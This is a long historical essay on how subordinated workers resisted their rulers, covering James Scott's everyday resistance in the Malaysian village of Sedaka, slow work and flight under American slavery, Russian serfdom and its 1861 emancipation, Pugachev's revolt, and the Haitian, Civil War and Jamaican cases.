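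A strike could go badly for an occupied people if they ran out of food before the occupier did, as happened in the Netherlands. About 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, at the request of the Dutch government in London, to help an Allied attack. The attack failed to free the north and west of the country. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains and banned food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The ban, a lack of fuel and a hard winter caused a famine that killed some 20,000 people. The railways were essential to the Dutch economy, but Dutch cities depended on them more than the German army did.

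### Defeat in 1945

Most foreign workers in Germany were still there when Allied troops reached them. By then, bombing and the loss of territory had wrecked the German economy, and armies advancing from east and west were ending German control district by district. No strike or revolt by the workers did nearly as much to end it.

The SS killed many prisoners in those last months, when it no longer had much use for their work. In mid-January 1945 the concentration camps held about 714,000 people. As the front approached, guards marched prisoners away from the camps and shot those who fell behind. At most 475,000 of them survived the war. The occupation of Copenhagen and Amsterdam lasted until the German forces there surrendered in early May, ten months after the Danish strike and more than four years after the Dutch one.

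## Everyday resistance and what it won

Prisoners who sabotaged German rockets tried to make the damage look like bad workmanship. People who can't safely strike or revolt have often resisted in similar ways, by working slowly, stealing food, pretending not to understand an order or disappearing for a few days. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott called such small, deniable acts everyday resistance. He thought historians had paid too much attention to peasant rebellions, which are rare and usually fail.

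Scott counts an act as resistance if people in a subordinate class mean it to reduce what a higher class takes from them, or to advance their own claims. Everyday resisters usually take what they want without challenging the official rules, whereas rebels challenge their rulers openly and workers who bargain state their demands and wait for an answer. A deserter, for example, slips away from the army at night rather than trying to get rid of the officers, as a mutineer would. Scott excludes self-help at the expense of other poor people, so a laborer who steals rice from another laborer to survive isn't resisting.

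In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished two kinds of talk. The public transcript is what the powerful and their subordinates say and do in front of each other. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say about the powerful out of their hearing. In the Malaysian village where Scott did his research, people addressed one rich landowner as "Pak Haji", a respectful title, but behind his back they called him "Pak Ceti", after a caste of moneylenders.

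### A rice village after the harvesters came

Scott lived in the village for fourteen months between 1978 and 1980. It had about seventy households and lay in the rice-growing plain of Kedah, in northwestern Malaysia. He called it Sedaka to hide its identity. In the early 1970s a new irrigation scheme let farmers grow two crops a year, and for a while even the poorest families had plenty of work. Combine harvesters arrived in 1976, and by 1979 they were cutting 60 percent of the village's rice. A year later they were cutting more than 80 percent. Rosni, a widow who led a gang of women workers, and her daughter earned 350 Malaysian dollars from cutting rice in one season of 1978, and 70 in a season the following year.

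The poor of Sedaka were legally free, so their situation was much milder than slavery. But they feared the police, and they depended on richer neighbors for work and land.

Elsewhere in the region, people had attacked the first experimental machines in 1970. They threw batteries into irrigation ditches and put sand in fuel tanks, always at night. Other villagers told the police they knew nothing, and the authorities prosecuted nobody. Scott heard of no such attacks in Sedaka, where the women tried a boycott instead. Farmers still needed them to plant rice seedlings by hand, so three of the five gangs let it be known that they would be reluctant to plant for anyone who had used a combine.

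When the planting season of 1977 came, the women said they were busy and would come later, rather than refusing outright. After more than two weeks, six farmers let it be known that they were arranging for outside workers, and the women gave in before they lost the work for good. Workers in other villages were trying the same thing, with little contact between them. Rosni once learned that her gang was planting for a farmer whose local workers would not plant for him because he had used a combine.

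Smaller efforts did better. Heavy rain in 1979 flattened much of the rice, so farmers needed people to harvest it by hand. Men who threshed the grain walked off two farms and sent word that they were sick or had other work. Their pay rose from about two dollars a sack to at least three. Poor tenants also refused to outbid each other for land, which probably kept rents a little lower.

Thieves took perhaps 20 to 25 sacks of rice in the season Scott recorded, less than one percent of the harvest but more than half the amount farmers gave away in charity afterward. Nobody in Sedaka reported these thefts to the police, partly because farmers feared the thieves would come back for more.

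This resistance did not stop the combines or win back lost land. The combines made theft harder, because a farmer could bring in a whole crop in one day instead of leaving sacks in the field overnight. They also lowered the standing of the poor in the village. Rich farmers had invited poor neighbors to feasts and lent them money largely because they needed workers. Once they needed fewer, they invited the poor less often, and some stopped greeting them on the village path.

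Former slaves in the British Caribbean, by contrast, did best after planters gave up and left. Land probably explains the difference. Most of Sedaka's poor had little or no land of their own, so losing an employer mainly meant losing an income.

### Why such acts were hard to stop

Everyday resistance avoids much of Olson's collective action problem, because someone who works less carefully can benefit the same day, whatever the others do.

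Threshing in Sedaka shows how everyday resistance worked. A thresher beats bundles of cut rice against a tub to knock the grain loose. The first two or three strokes remove 80 to 90 percent of it, but getting most of the rest may take six or seven. The farmer wanted all his grain but paid by the sack, so a man who moved on after two or three strokes could fill ten sacks in a day and earn 20 dollars instead of 10 or 12. His wife could then gather the grain left on the stalks. Farmers walked around their fields to watch the threshers, who gave each bundle fewer strokes when the farmer was at the far end.

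To punish a worker for slowing down, an employer has to notice the loss, find out who caused it and decide that it was deliberate. There is no leader to arrest, and informers are less useful than they were against Gabriel's plan in Virginia, because a worker can slow down without telling anyone. An employer could punish everyone, but would then lose their work while they were hurt or locked up. If many people slow down, each of them is also less likely to be caught.

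Resisters depend on each other a good deal. In *Everyday Forms of Resistance*, a later summary of his argument, Scott points out that even a slave who steals or works slowly needs other slaves to keep quiet. People can also punish those who act against the group. In Sedaka, a man named Samat offered a landlord 20 dollars more in rent and got part of the land that his neighbor Rokiah was farming. Her family stopped speaking to his. Some villagers thought she was also behind an informal boycott of his shop, which later closed.

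The secrecy of everyday resistance also makes it hard to win anything permanent. Employers can't agree to demands they have never heard, and they can stop tolerating a habit without breaking a promise.

### Slow work and short escapes under American slavery

Enslaved people in the United States risked far more than the poor of Sedaka. American slave revolts ended in death for the rebels, and Scott thinks this is largely why most slaves preferred to work slowly, steal or run away.

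Slave owners complained constantly about slow work, pretended illness and broken tools. In 1942 Raymond and Alice Bauer collected many of these complaints and argued that much of the behavior was deliberate. Frederick Law Olmsted, a northern journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, saw slaves using very heavy, clumsy hoes. Owners told him that the slaves would soon break anything lighter. Many owners blamed the damage on stupidity or laziness, which protected slaves who broke tools on purpose. But some of the damage may have come from indifference, since slaves had little reason to take care of their owners' tools.

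Many people also ran away for a few days or weeks without trying to reach the North. They hid in nearby woods or swamps while friends and relatives brought them food. Some were escaping a whipping, and others wanted to see a husband or wife on another plantation. A few sent word that they would come back if the owner promised not to whip them. An owner in the middle of a harvest had some reason to agree, though many runaways were whipped anyway.

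On the rice coast of South Carolina and Georgia, slaves had a more formal limit on their work. Under the task system, an overseer gave each worker a fixed amount to do, often a quarter of an acre, and those who finished early had the rest of the day to themselves. The historian Philip Morgan describes how they used this time to grow crops and raise animals, some of which they sold. In most of the cotton South, slaves worked in gangs for the whole day, although many also had small gardens.

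Planters had their own reasons to accept the task system. Many left the coast during the malarial summer, and an overseer could easily check whether someone had finished a marked plot. But workers also defended it. Olmsted reported that custom had fixed the size of the tasks, and that a planter who raised them much risked a general flight to the swamp. Planters knew the workers could all leave and hide there, which gave the workers leverage.

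### What plantation records show

Whatever slaves held back, owners still got a great deal of work out of them. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode studied plantation books that recorded how much cotton each slave picked. They found that the average amount a slave picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise mainly to torture, arguing that overseers kept raising each picker's quota and whipped those who fell short. Olmstead and Rhode attribute it mainly to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick.

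Better plants could raise the total even if the whip kept people picking, so both explanations could be true. The books can't show how much more people could have picked if they had wanted to, but they make it hard to believe that slow work seriously threatened the planters' profits.

Historians have also disagreed about how to interpret records of punishment. Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter, left a list of about 160 whippings over roughly two years. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that this came to 0.7 whippings per worker per year, and argued that planters relied on rewards more than earlier historians had thought. Herbert Gutman replied that 160 whippings in two years meant one every four or five days. Gutman's figure is more useful for judging terror, because a whipping also frightens the people who see it or hear about it.

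### Did people accept their rulers' ideas?

One objection to Scott is that obedient people may really accept the system they live under. The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, writing in prison in the 1920s and 1930s, used the word hegemony for rule that rests on this acceptance. A ruling class can use its influence over schools, churches and newspapers to spread ideas that justify its position. If this succeeds, workers consent to being ruled, and the rulers seldom need force.

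Scott replies that the evidence for such consent comes mostly from the public transcript, where people have good reasons to pretend. He also thinks theories of hegemony confuse what people believe is inevitable with what they believe is just. Hamzah, a poor villager, told him that complaining about the machines was useless because other people would take the work. Hamzah wasn't saying the machines were fair. Scott adds that people can use their rulers' ideals against them. Sedaka's rich farmers had long described themselves as generous, so the poor could accuse them of being stingy.

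Scott's argument is convincing about Sedaka, where he spent long enough to hear what people said in private. But private talk isn't always sincere either, since people may exaggerate to please their friends. The poor of Sedaka also mostly wanted the rich to return to their old duties, which one could see as loyalty to an older hegemony. Scott answers that those duties served poor people's interests.

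It is harder to know what enslaved Americans thought, because much of the evidence comes from interviews and memoirs recorded after they were free. At least some of those who helped their owners were sincere. George Wilson, who exposed the planned revolt in Charleston, apparently believed that joining it would be a mortal sin. That belief helped slaveholders, but he could have objected to killing without approving of slavery.

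### Was it resistance if people were only hungry?

Scott's definition requires intention, which is hard to prove when people are hiding what they do. The historian Gerald Mullin considered field slaves' laziness and petty theft a limited and perhaps self-indulgent kind of rebellion. He took organized theft that supplied black markets more seriously, as resistance to slavery itself.

Scott replies that the motives can't be separated. Slaves who secretly butchered their master's hog may have been claiming a right to decent food, but they also liked roast pork. Thieves rarely explain themselves, so he would infer their intentions from a regular pattern of stealing from people who take from them. In Sedaka he twice heard poor men joke that stolen rice was a charitable gift one takes for oneself.

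Scott is right that resistance doesn't have to be selfless, since strikers want higher pay too. But theft from the rich is weak evidence of an intention to resist because, as he admits, they were the obvious people to steal from, having the most rice. Whether the owner changed anything in response is a better measure of workers' leverage than their motives are. For example, an owner who gave people more meat to stop them from stealing hogs had made a concession.

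### Did small gains help the rulers?

Small gains might also have made slavery more stable. Eugene Genovese argued in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) that day-to-day resistance usually implied some accommodation with slavery, because slaves were objecting to violations of rules they otherwise lived by. Some planters reasoned similarly. Roswell King Jr., who managed a large Georgia plantation, wrote in 1828 that a slave with a well-stocked poultry house and a crop coming up would never run away.

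Scott replies that theft and slow work take real food and labor from the owner, so they do more than let people vent their anger. He adds that people who resist quietly may resist openly when their rulers weaken. He doubts, for example, that the French peasants who burned their lords' houses in 1789 had been perfectly loyal the year before. He also warns that historians who count only open struggle as resistance may just be measuring how harsh the repression was.

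These replies are stronger against the idea that grumbling replaces action than against King's point. A garden improved a family's life and saved the slaveholder money on food, but it also gave the family something to lose. King exaggerated, since people with gardens did run away, but he was probably right that property made some of them more reluctant to leave.

### How large the gains were

Scott warned against romanticizing these methods, which he thought would usually reduce exploitation only slightly. They can have much larger effects when enough people use them against a government. Malaysian rice farmers, rich and poor, gave the state less than a fifth of the religious tithe they owed, without holding any protest marches. By 1954, Hungarian peasants resisting forced deliveries to the communist government had hidden about 1.3 million acres from the official records. The government then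 eased its demands, and Scott cites a historian who thinks the peasants' resistance was the main reason.

A ruler who needs what people produce can also respond to resistance with more force. Soviet peasants hid grain and destroyed livestock in 1929 and 1930. Stalin, who later accused them of waging a "quiet" war against the state, forced them onto collective farms. Millions died in the famine and deportations that followed. Production fell sharply, but the government took control of more of the grain.

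American slaveholders could tolerate a good deal of slow work and petty theft because these didn't threaten their ownership of anyone. Mass flight during the Civil War did threaten it, but by then enslaved people could run to the Union army. Before the war, slaveholders' dependence on their labor gave many enslaved people some say over how fast they worked, what they ate and which hours were their own, but almost never over who ruled. A planter on the rice coast could sell a woman's children even if he didn't dare add much to her daily task.

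## Russian serfdom, revolt and emancipation from above

Tsar Alexander II ended Russian nobles' power over their serfs by decree in 1861, whereas American slaveholders kept their power over enslaved people until they lost a war. Alexander had told the nobles that he feared a revolt, although none had forced him to free the serfs.

At the last census of serfs, in 1858, a little over 100,000 nobles owned about 22 million serfs, roughly a third of the empire's population. Four-fifths of the serfs belonged to nobles who owned more than 100 male serfs each. Almost as many peasants as there were serfs lived on land owned by the state or the royal family. Most were state peasants, who had more rights than serfs and usually more land.

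Serfs owed their owners labor dues, often about three days' work a week on the owner's fields, or cash dues, which some paid in goods. Many owed both. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen explain in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015) that labor dues predominated where the soil was rich. In the less fertile north, more serfs owed cash and earned it partly from crafts and trade. An owner could flog or imprison serfs, exile them to Siberia, or sell them.

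### How estates ran without their owners

Many of the richest nobles lived in Moscow or St. Petersburg and owned estates in several provinces. They sent written orders to bailiffs, who relied on the village commune to carry them out. The heads of the village's households ran the commune, which divided the land among families and chose men for the army.

The village was also collectively liable for taxes and dues. If 50 households each owed 20 rubles a year and five ran away, the other 45 would still have to find 1,000 rubles, or about 22 each. A man who fled stayed on the tax rolls until the next census, which could be fifteen years away. His neighbors therefore had a reason to stop him from leaving, and the owner did not have to pay them to do it.

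Conscription gave the commune a way to punish people. Until 1834 a recruit served for 25 years, and families mourned him as if he had died. Because each village had to supply a certain number of men, the household heads could send a thief or a disobedient young man. The owner lost almost nothing by this, since the army would have taken somebody anyway.

In *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), the historian Steven Hoch studied Petrovskoe, a Gagarin family estate in Tambov province whose serfs owed labor dues. Between 1826 and 1828 the estate's managers had nearly four in five of the adult men flogged at least once, and about a quarter more than once. That comes to at least 0.5 floggings per man a year, compared with Fogel and Engerman's figure of 0.7 per worker on Barrow's cotton plantation. The most common offense at Petrovskoe was theft, usually of the Gagarins' wood or grain.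 The serfs thought it was wrong to steal from each other but regarded the Gagarins' property as their own.

Hoch thought floggings mattered less than the authority of older serfs. Three generations often lived in one house under a man over forty, who arranged his children's marriages and could keep them from moving out. The estate assigned land and work to married couples, so the household head and the bailiff both wanted young people to marry early and stay. If a son resisted, the two men could have him beaten or sent to the army. Hoch concluded that "the social oppression of serf over serf" far outweighed the landlord's economic exploitation.

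The two are hard to separate that neatly, because the household heads' power came partly from the landlord's and the state's demands. But Hoch's account explains how a few managers could control a large village. It also shows a form of co-optation that required unusually little from the landlord. Few slaves in Jamaica could hope to become drivers, but a young man at Petrovskoe who hated obeying his father could expect to run a household himself one day.

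Tracy Dennison found a very different estate at Voshchazhnikovo, in Yaroslavl province northeast of Moscow. It belonged to the Sheremetyevs, one of Russia's richest families, and its serfs owed cash. In *The Institutional Framework of Russian Serfdom* (2011), she describes serfs who hired laborers, lent money and bought land in their owner's name. The Sheremetyevs governed the estate by written rules, and their officials registered contracts and settled disputes, often for a fee. The family profited because serfs who could rely on contracts earned more and could pay more.

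Serfs at Voshchazhnikovo had property to lose and an estate office to complain to, so they had less reason to rebel than serfs who had neither. But they had no protection against the Sheremetyevs, who could change the rules. Petrovskoe and Voshchazhnikovo are only two estates, and both left unusually good records, so life there may not be typical of how most serfs lived.

### Pugachev's rebellion

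The last great revolt involving serfs began in September 1773 among the Cossacks of the Yaik River, on the empire's southeastern edge. Cossacks were frontier soldiers with their own communities, and those on the Yaik had mutinied the year before over their shrinking self-government. Emelian Pugachev, a Cossack deserter from farther west, told them he was Tsar Peter III. The real Peter had died in 1762, days after his wife overthrew him and became Catherine II.

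Pugachev started with fewer than a hundred men and within weeks had thousands. He besieged the fortress of Orenburg for about six months. Bashkirs, a Muslim people who had lost land to Russian settlers and ironworks, joined him in large numbers. So did workers from the Urals factories, many of them peasants whom the government had forced to work there. Some of the workers cast cannon for his army.

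Most serfs lived farther west and rose only in the summer of 1774. By then the army had driven Pugachev away from Orenburg, and he had burned much of Kazan and lost another battle. He then crossed the Volga and issued a decree that freed the serfs, gave them the land, abolished the poll tax and conscription, and told them to hang the nobles. Some villagers killed their masters without ever having seen him. About 1,500 nobles died in the revolt, including women and children.

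A peace treaty with the Ottoman Empire that July let Catherine send more troops against Pugachev. They routed him near the lower Volga in August. A few weeks later some of his own Cossacks seized him and handed him over to save themselves, and the government executed him in Moscow in January 1775.

Pugachev's claim to be Tsar Peter III made it much easier for Cossacks, Bashkirs and serfs to act together. They wanted different things and had little reason to follow one another, but they all knew who the tsar was. Many peasants believed that a good tsar wanted to help them but that nobles stood in his way. In 1762 Peter III had released the nobles from compulsory service to the state. Serfs had served the nobles partly so that the nobles could serve the tsar, so it was easy to imagine that he had meant to free the serfs next and that the nobles had removed him for it.

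Because Pugachev claimed to be the tsar, a serf who joined him could tell himself that he was obeying his ruler, which probably made him more willing to join. When a messenger read one of Pugachev's decrees aloud in a village, the people there knew that their neighbors had heard it too. A serf who doubted the claim might still join if he expected his neighbors to do so. The Cossacks closest to Pugachev followed him even though they knew who he really was.

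The claim did not hold the coalition together for long. Most rebels wanted to fight near home, and Bashkirs burned factories and villages whose Russian inhabitants might otherwise have been their allies.

Catherine's troops set up gallows in rebel villages. She renamed the Yaik River the Ural so that people would forget the revolt, and in 1775 she created smaller provinces with more officials. Her government later raised the pay of peasants assigned to factories. But it did nothing to free the serfs, and in 1783 it bound many Ukrainian peasants to the land.

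### Why the tsar ended serfdom

No later revolt before 1861 came close to Pugachev's, but rulers remembered his. In 1839 the political police warned Nicholas I, Alexander's father, that serfdom was a powder magazine under the state. Nicholas called serfdom an evil in 1842 but said that touching it would be worse.

Tsars also had to fear the nobles. Finkel and colleagues recount that Tsar Paul I died in a palace coup in 1801, partly because nobles resented his attempt to guarantee serfs a minimum amount of land. His successors made smaller reforms. They freed the serfs of the Baltic provinces between 1816 and 1819 but gave them no land, so the freed serfs still depended on their old masters for work.

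The Crimean War changed the government's view of the risks. Russia lost to Britain, France and their allies in 1856, even though it was fighting close to home and had a far larger army than they had sent. A serf who became a soldier became legally free, so the government could hardly train men for a few years and then send them home to their owners as reserves. Instead, it had to keep an enormous army in peacetime. General Dmitry Milyutin, later minister of war, argued that Russia could not have a modern army while serfdom lasted.

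Money was also a problem, because the war had been expensive and the nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs to state banks. But Domar and a fellow economist, Mark Machina, found that serfdom was still profitable for landowners, so it was not dying out on its own. Many educated Russians, including some senior officials, also thought it was morally wrong.

In 1856 Alexander told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to end serfdom "from above" than to wait for it to end "from below". He had reason to exaggerate the danger, because he was trying to persuade people who would lose by the reform. His private reactions to a secret committee's reports are better evidence of his views, and according to Finkel and colleagues, they also reveal a fear of spontaneous peasant revolution. He had some cause for this fear, since rumors had spread during the war that men who joined the militia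 would be freed, and peasants had left their villages to enlist.

Defeat in the Crimea explains the timing of Russia's emancipation better than fear of revolt does, since Nicholas I had the same fear and left serfdom in place. Not every government that freed its serfs acted out of fear. Prussian peasants were mostly obedient, and the Prussian government was trying largely to improve its finances. In Russia, fear probably mattered more to the terms of emancipation, since millions of freed people without land would have been much more dangerous than those with some land.

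### The terms of 1861

The serfs became free at once, in the sense that nobody could own or sell them. They then had to pay for land that many of them considered theirs already. The process went roughly like this:

1. For about two years they went on paying dues. Cash dues stayed at roughly the old level, while labor dues fell substantially.
2. The landowner had a year to draw up a charter setting out how much land the peasants would use and what they would owe. An official called a peace arbitrator, who was himself a noble, checked it.
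3. The landowner could agree to give the peasants a quarter of the maximum allotment for nothing. Otherwise he could keep renting land to them or sell it to the village.
4. If he sold it, the state paid him most of the price, and the village repaid the state over 49 years.

The government based the price on the dues rather than on what the land was worth. Suppose a man had owed 9 rubles a year. At 6 percent interest, 150 rubles would produce that income, so the price was 150. The state advanced the landowner up to 80 percent of it, or 120 rubles, and the peasant might owe the landowner the remaining 30 directly. The peasant paid the state 6 percent of the 120 each year, or 7.20 rubles, for 49 years, a total of about 353 rubles. In the north, where serfs had often earned their dues in workshops or towns, they were in effect buying back their own labor.

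The village remained collectively liable, and nobody could leave the commune without paying off a full share of its debt. Landowners also used the charters to cut off part of the land that peasants had been farming, or to swap good fields for bad ones. Peasants had refused or failed to sign about half of the 73,195 charters in effect at the start of 1863.

### Unrest after the reform

To find out whether emancipation had calmed the countryside, Finkel and colleagues used a chronicle of peasant unrest that Soviet historians compiled from police reports, ministry papers and other records. They coded every entry from 1851 to 1871 and analyzed 3,615 events in 45 provinces. They compared the change in unrest among serfs with that among state and royal peasants, whom the reform of 1861 did not directly affect. A bad harvest or more thorough record-keeping should have affected the figures for both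 groups, so a rise among serfs alone would suggest that the reform caused it.

In 1861 and 1862, serfs refused to pay, work or accept the terms of emancipation about eight times as often as in the previous decade, an increase of 8.35 refusals a year in the average province. Among other peasants, refusals fell by 0.04 a year. Theft and violence also rose, by about two events a year. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order. After 1862, refusals among former serfs fell slightly below their old level, though the remaining disturbances tended to be larger.

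In those two years, 387 disturbances concerned liberation, and most of them were about its terms. Many peasants could not believe the tsar had meant them to pay, and expected a second, real manifesto. In April 1861 Anton Petrov, a peasant in the village of Bezdna near Kazan, studied the statutes and announced that he had found the true freedom in them. Thousands gathered around his house to protect him. Soldiers fired into the crowd, killed at least fifty, and later shot Petrov. Belief in a good tsar still helped peasants act together nearly ninety years after Pugachev.

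Unrest over the terms was greater where the soil was fertile, since the land there was more worth fighting for. It also seems to have been greater where labor dues were common, though this result was clear in only one of two statistical models. Finkel and colleagues suggest that communes in those areas had organized work on the owner's fields, so villagers were used to acting together. If so, the communes helped serfs resist, although they had earlier helped nobles control them.

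The ministry of internal affairs reported to the tsar more often from 1858, which might have made the rise look larger than it was. But the pattern remained when Finkel and colleagues used only the archive that held mainly the political police's records, and when they compared 1861 and 1862 with just the three years before. The reform led to more unrest, but they can't tell from this method whether there would have been even more if Alexander had refused to free the serfs after raising their hopes.

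Finkel and Gehlbach later modeled the same problem in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, treating a promised reform as an implicit contract. People judge what they receive against what the ruler promised. If local landowners carry out the reform, people receive more when the ruler promises more, but they are also more likely to rebel.

### What freedom did to output

In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018), Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared provinces that had many serfs with those that had few, before and after emancipation. They measured farming, industry and peasants' living standards, and accounted for existing regional trends. Before the reform, provinces where most farm workers were serfs lagged behind the others. Afterward they caught up substantially, though not completely. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that Russia would have been about 50 percent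 richer by 1913 if the serfs had been freed in 1820. An estimate that spans almost a century depends heavily on its assumptions, so it is much less certain than the catch-up.

They think the main reason was that landlords could no longer raise dues whenever serfs produced more. Suppose a family grows 100 sacks of grain and owes 40. One year it works harder and grows 120. If the landlord notices and raises the dues to 60, the family will have to work that hard every year just to keep the same 60 sacks as before. It is better off hiding how much it can grow. Once a charter fixed the dues, the family could keep the extra grain. The gains were smaller where communes periodically redistributed land, probably because a family that improved its strip might lose it.

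Serfdom could therefore be profitable for the nobles and still leave the country poorer. Alexander II needed taxes and soldiers from the whole economy, so he could gain from a reform that cost many landowners money. He also gave up much less control than they did. He remained an autocrat, and the army that had put down the unrest was still loyal to him.

### Leverage used and leverage feared

Serfs used their leverage when they refused to pay in 1861. Leverage can also change what a ruler does before anyone uses it. When Alexander spoke to the Moscow nobles in 1856, he was responding partly to the possibility of a mass refusal that might never happen. This kind of concession from above spares people the dangers of organizing a revolt, but it usually gets them less.

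Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a revolt that would transfer 1,000 rubles from him to his serfs. If a concession would remove that risk completely, he should be willing to pay up to 100 rubles. The serfs would get at most a tenth of what a successful revolt would bring them. The ruler also chooses when to concede and who carries it out. The provincial committees that discussed emancipation consisted entirely of nobles.

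More unrest didn't always bring larger concessions, either. In 1864 the government set up the *zemstvo*, an elected local assembly in which peasants held some of the seats. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues found that peasants received fewer seats in districts that had seen more unrest in the preceding years. This fits a theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that people who can threaten a ruler every year can make him keep his promises, so he can placate them without sharing power. People whose chance to revolt will soon pass have reason to demand seats while they can. But officials may simply have been reluctant to give power to people they feared.

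Former serfs were still paying for their land in 1905. That year strikes spread through the cities and mutinies through the armed forces, and peasants burned thousands of manor houses. In November the government halved the payments for 1906 and promised to cancel all payments from the beginning of 1907.

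## Cases in which dependence helped to end control

Russia's government cancelled the redemption payments owed by former serfs soon after losing a war with Japan, and the helots of Messenia became free after a foreign army defeated Sparta's. It is hard to say how much the workers themselves contributed in either case. They clearly contributed a good deal in Haiti, the American South, Jamaica and South Africa, though usually during a war or a dispute among their rulers that made success easier.

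### Haiti, 1791 to 1804

In 1789 Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, had nearly half a million slaves, about 30,000 white people and almost as many free people of color, some of whom owned slaves. Slaves outnumbered everyone else by roughly eight to one. They grew about two-fifths of the sugar that Europe consumed, and they died so fast that planters bought tens of thousands more people from Africa every year.

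On Sunday, August 14, 1791, some 200 slaves from about 100 plantations met in the north of the colony. Most were drivers, coachmen or others who could travel without arousing suspicion. Someone read out a false report that the king had granted slaves three free days a week, and the delegates agreed to revolt. A few slaves then set a fire too early and revealed the plan under questioning, but the planters did little about the warning. On the night of August 22 the rebels began burning cane fields and killing white people. By the end of September they had destroyed about a thousand plantations.

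Late that year two leaders of the revolt, Jean-François and Georges Biassou, offered to send most of the rebels back to work in return for freedom for themselves and at most a few hundred others. The colonial assembly refused.

The free population was too divided to defeat the rebels. White royalists and republicans were fighting over the French Revolution, and free people of color were fighting white people for equal rights, which France granted them in 1792. The following year France went to war with Spain and Britain. Spain armed thousands of the rebels, including Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became their most capable general. The French commissioners who governed the colony badly needed soldiers. In June 1793 they promised freedom to rebels who would help them against a mutinous governor, and in August one commissioner freed all the slaves in the north. The government in Paris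 abolished slavery in every French colony in February 1794, and Toussaint changed sides to fight for France that spring. British troops held parts of the colony until 1798, but yellow fever and malaria killed more than half of them.

By 1801 Toussaint Louverture governed all of Saint-Domingue. He needed sugar and coffee to pay for his army, so he ordered former slaves back to the plantations to work for a share of the crop, and soldiers punished those who left.

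In 1802 Napoleon sent about 30,000 soldiers under General Charles Leclerc to take back control of Saint-Domingue. Leclerc captured Toussaint and won over most of the black generals, but they turned against him after hearing that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, another of its Caribbean colonies. That October Leclerc wrote to Napoleon that the French would have to kill all the black people in the mountains except children under twelve. Leclerc wanted a profitable colony, but France could replace the people it killed by buying more workers from Africa.

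Leclerc died of yellow fever within weeks. War with Britain resumed in 1803, and the British navy cut off French supplies. The rebels, now under Jean-Jacques Dessalines, won the last major battle in November and declared independence on January 1, 1804.

The historian J. R. McNeill argues that yellow fever did much of the damage to the French army. Many local people were immune, and Toussaint had told Dessalines to hold out until the rainy season, when he expected disease to destroy the French. But French soldiers also caught yellow fever in Guadeloupe, where they restored slavery, so disease alone can't explain their defeat in Saint-Domingue. The rebels in Saint-Domingue had an experienced army that could keep fighting while the French fell ill.

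### The American Civil War

Slaves in the American South could use the Civil War against their owners by joining the Union side. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois called their flight from the plantations a general strike and argued that it decided the war.

The Confederacy, the alliance of slave states that left the United States in 1861, had expected slavery to help it fight. An Alabama newspaper calculated that year that the Confederacy could send 600,000 white men to war because slaves would keep the farms going. Slaves also built its fortifications. That May, three of the men doing this work escaped to Fortress Monroe, a Union (northern) post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, declared them contraband of war, meaning enemy property he could keep, and put them to work. By the end of July he had taken in 900 people.

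Du Bois thought most slaves waited until they could see that the Union army would not send them back. He estimated that perhaps half a million people, or about one in eight, eventually took part. In *Episode 7*, a Civil War Monitor interview about the refugees, the historian Amy Murrell Taylor also puts the number who fled at 500,000 or more.

Enslaved people who fled to the Union side in the American Civil War hurt the Confederacy more than they would have by only stopping work, because the Union gained their labor. If 100 workers left the South and worked for the North, the difference between the two workforces would change by 200, rather than the 100 it would change by if they only stopped working. The fugitives dug trenches, drove wagons, cooked and told officers where Confederate troops were. About 190,000 black men served as Union soldiers and sailors.

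The Union army also helped the strikers hold out by feeding them, though irregularly, and many people suffered terribly from cold and disease in its camps. In 1863 some Union officers planned a simultaneous rising in which slaves would burn bridges and tear up railways across the South. Nothing came of the plan, Du Bois thought, because running away was easier and safer.

"General strike" is an odd name for this. Strikers usually stop work together, state their demands and expect to return. The enslaved people who left mostly did so in small groups without a common plan, and few wanted to go back. Du Bois wrote that ten people stayed on plantations for every one who escaped to the Union army. James Oakes (2019), in *DuBois's "General Strike"*, defends the idea because Du Bois defined the strike as a transfer of labor from planters to the Union. Oakes adds that Du Bois missed the disruption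 on plantations that the army never reached. Freed people on occupied plantations came closer to an ordinary strike when they forced planters to pay wages. In Louisiana, General Nathaniel Banks tried to make them work under half-military discipline, and they resisted until he improved the terms.

A larger dispute concerns how much credit the slaves deserve for ending slavery. McPherson (1995), in *Who Freed the Slaves?*, argues that the war was the essential condition, because every earlier slave revolt in North America had failed and a Confederate victory would have kept the millions who had not escaped in slavery. *The Path to Emancipation* (Cambridge University Press, 2015) argues instead that the essential condition was the slaves' resistance. Both can be right, since an outcome can have more than one necessary cause. But slaves had resisted for two centuries without ending slavery, so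 the war better explains why it ended when it did. The slaves' labor may also have helped decide the war. By its last year, Lincoln thought the Union could not win without its black soldiers.

According to AAIHS's *When Slaves Go on Strike*, most historians now accept that slaves played a central part in their own emancipation. But Oakes thinks Du Bois was wrong to portray the North as stumbling into emancipation. Republican politicians had predicted for years that slaves would flee to an invading army, and in August 1861 Congress passed a law that took slaves away from owners who used them to support the rebellion. So the fugitives had somewhere to go partly because people in power already wanted to weaken slavery.

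### Jamaica, 1831 to 1832

Sam Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher in western Jamaica, used prayer meetings to ask people to stop work after Christmas 1831 unless planters paid them wages. The sugar harvest was about to begin, so the planters would have lost money quickly. The Gleaner (2015) reports that Sharpe wanted his followers to use force only in self-defense, but that some were ready to fight for their freedom. On December 27 somebody set fire to a building on Kensington Estate, and the revolt spread across the west of the island.

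The militia and British troops took several weeks to suppress the rebellion. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* reports that around 500 of the island's 300,000 slaves died and that the rebels damaged about a tenth of its sugar estates. Understanding Slavery gives a higher toll of about 900 slaves killed in the fighting and more than 300 executed afterward. The rebels killed 14 white people. The authorities hanged Sharpe on May 23, 1832.

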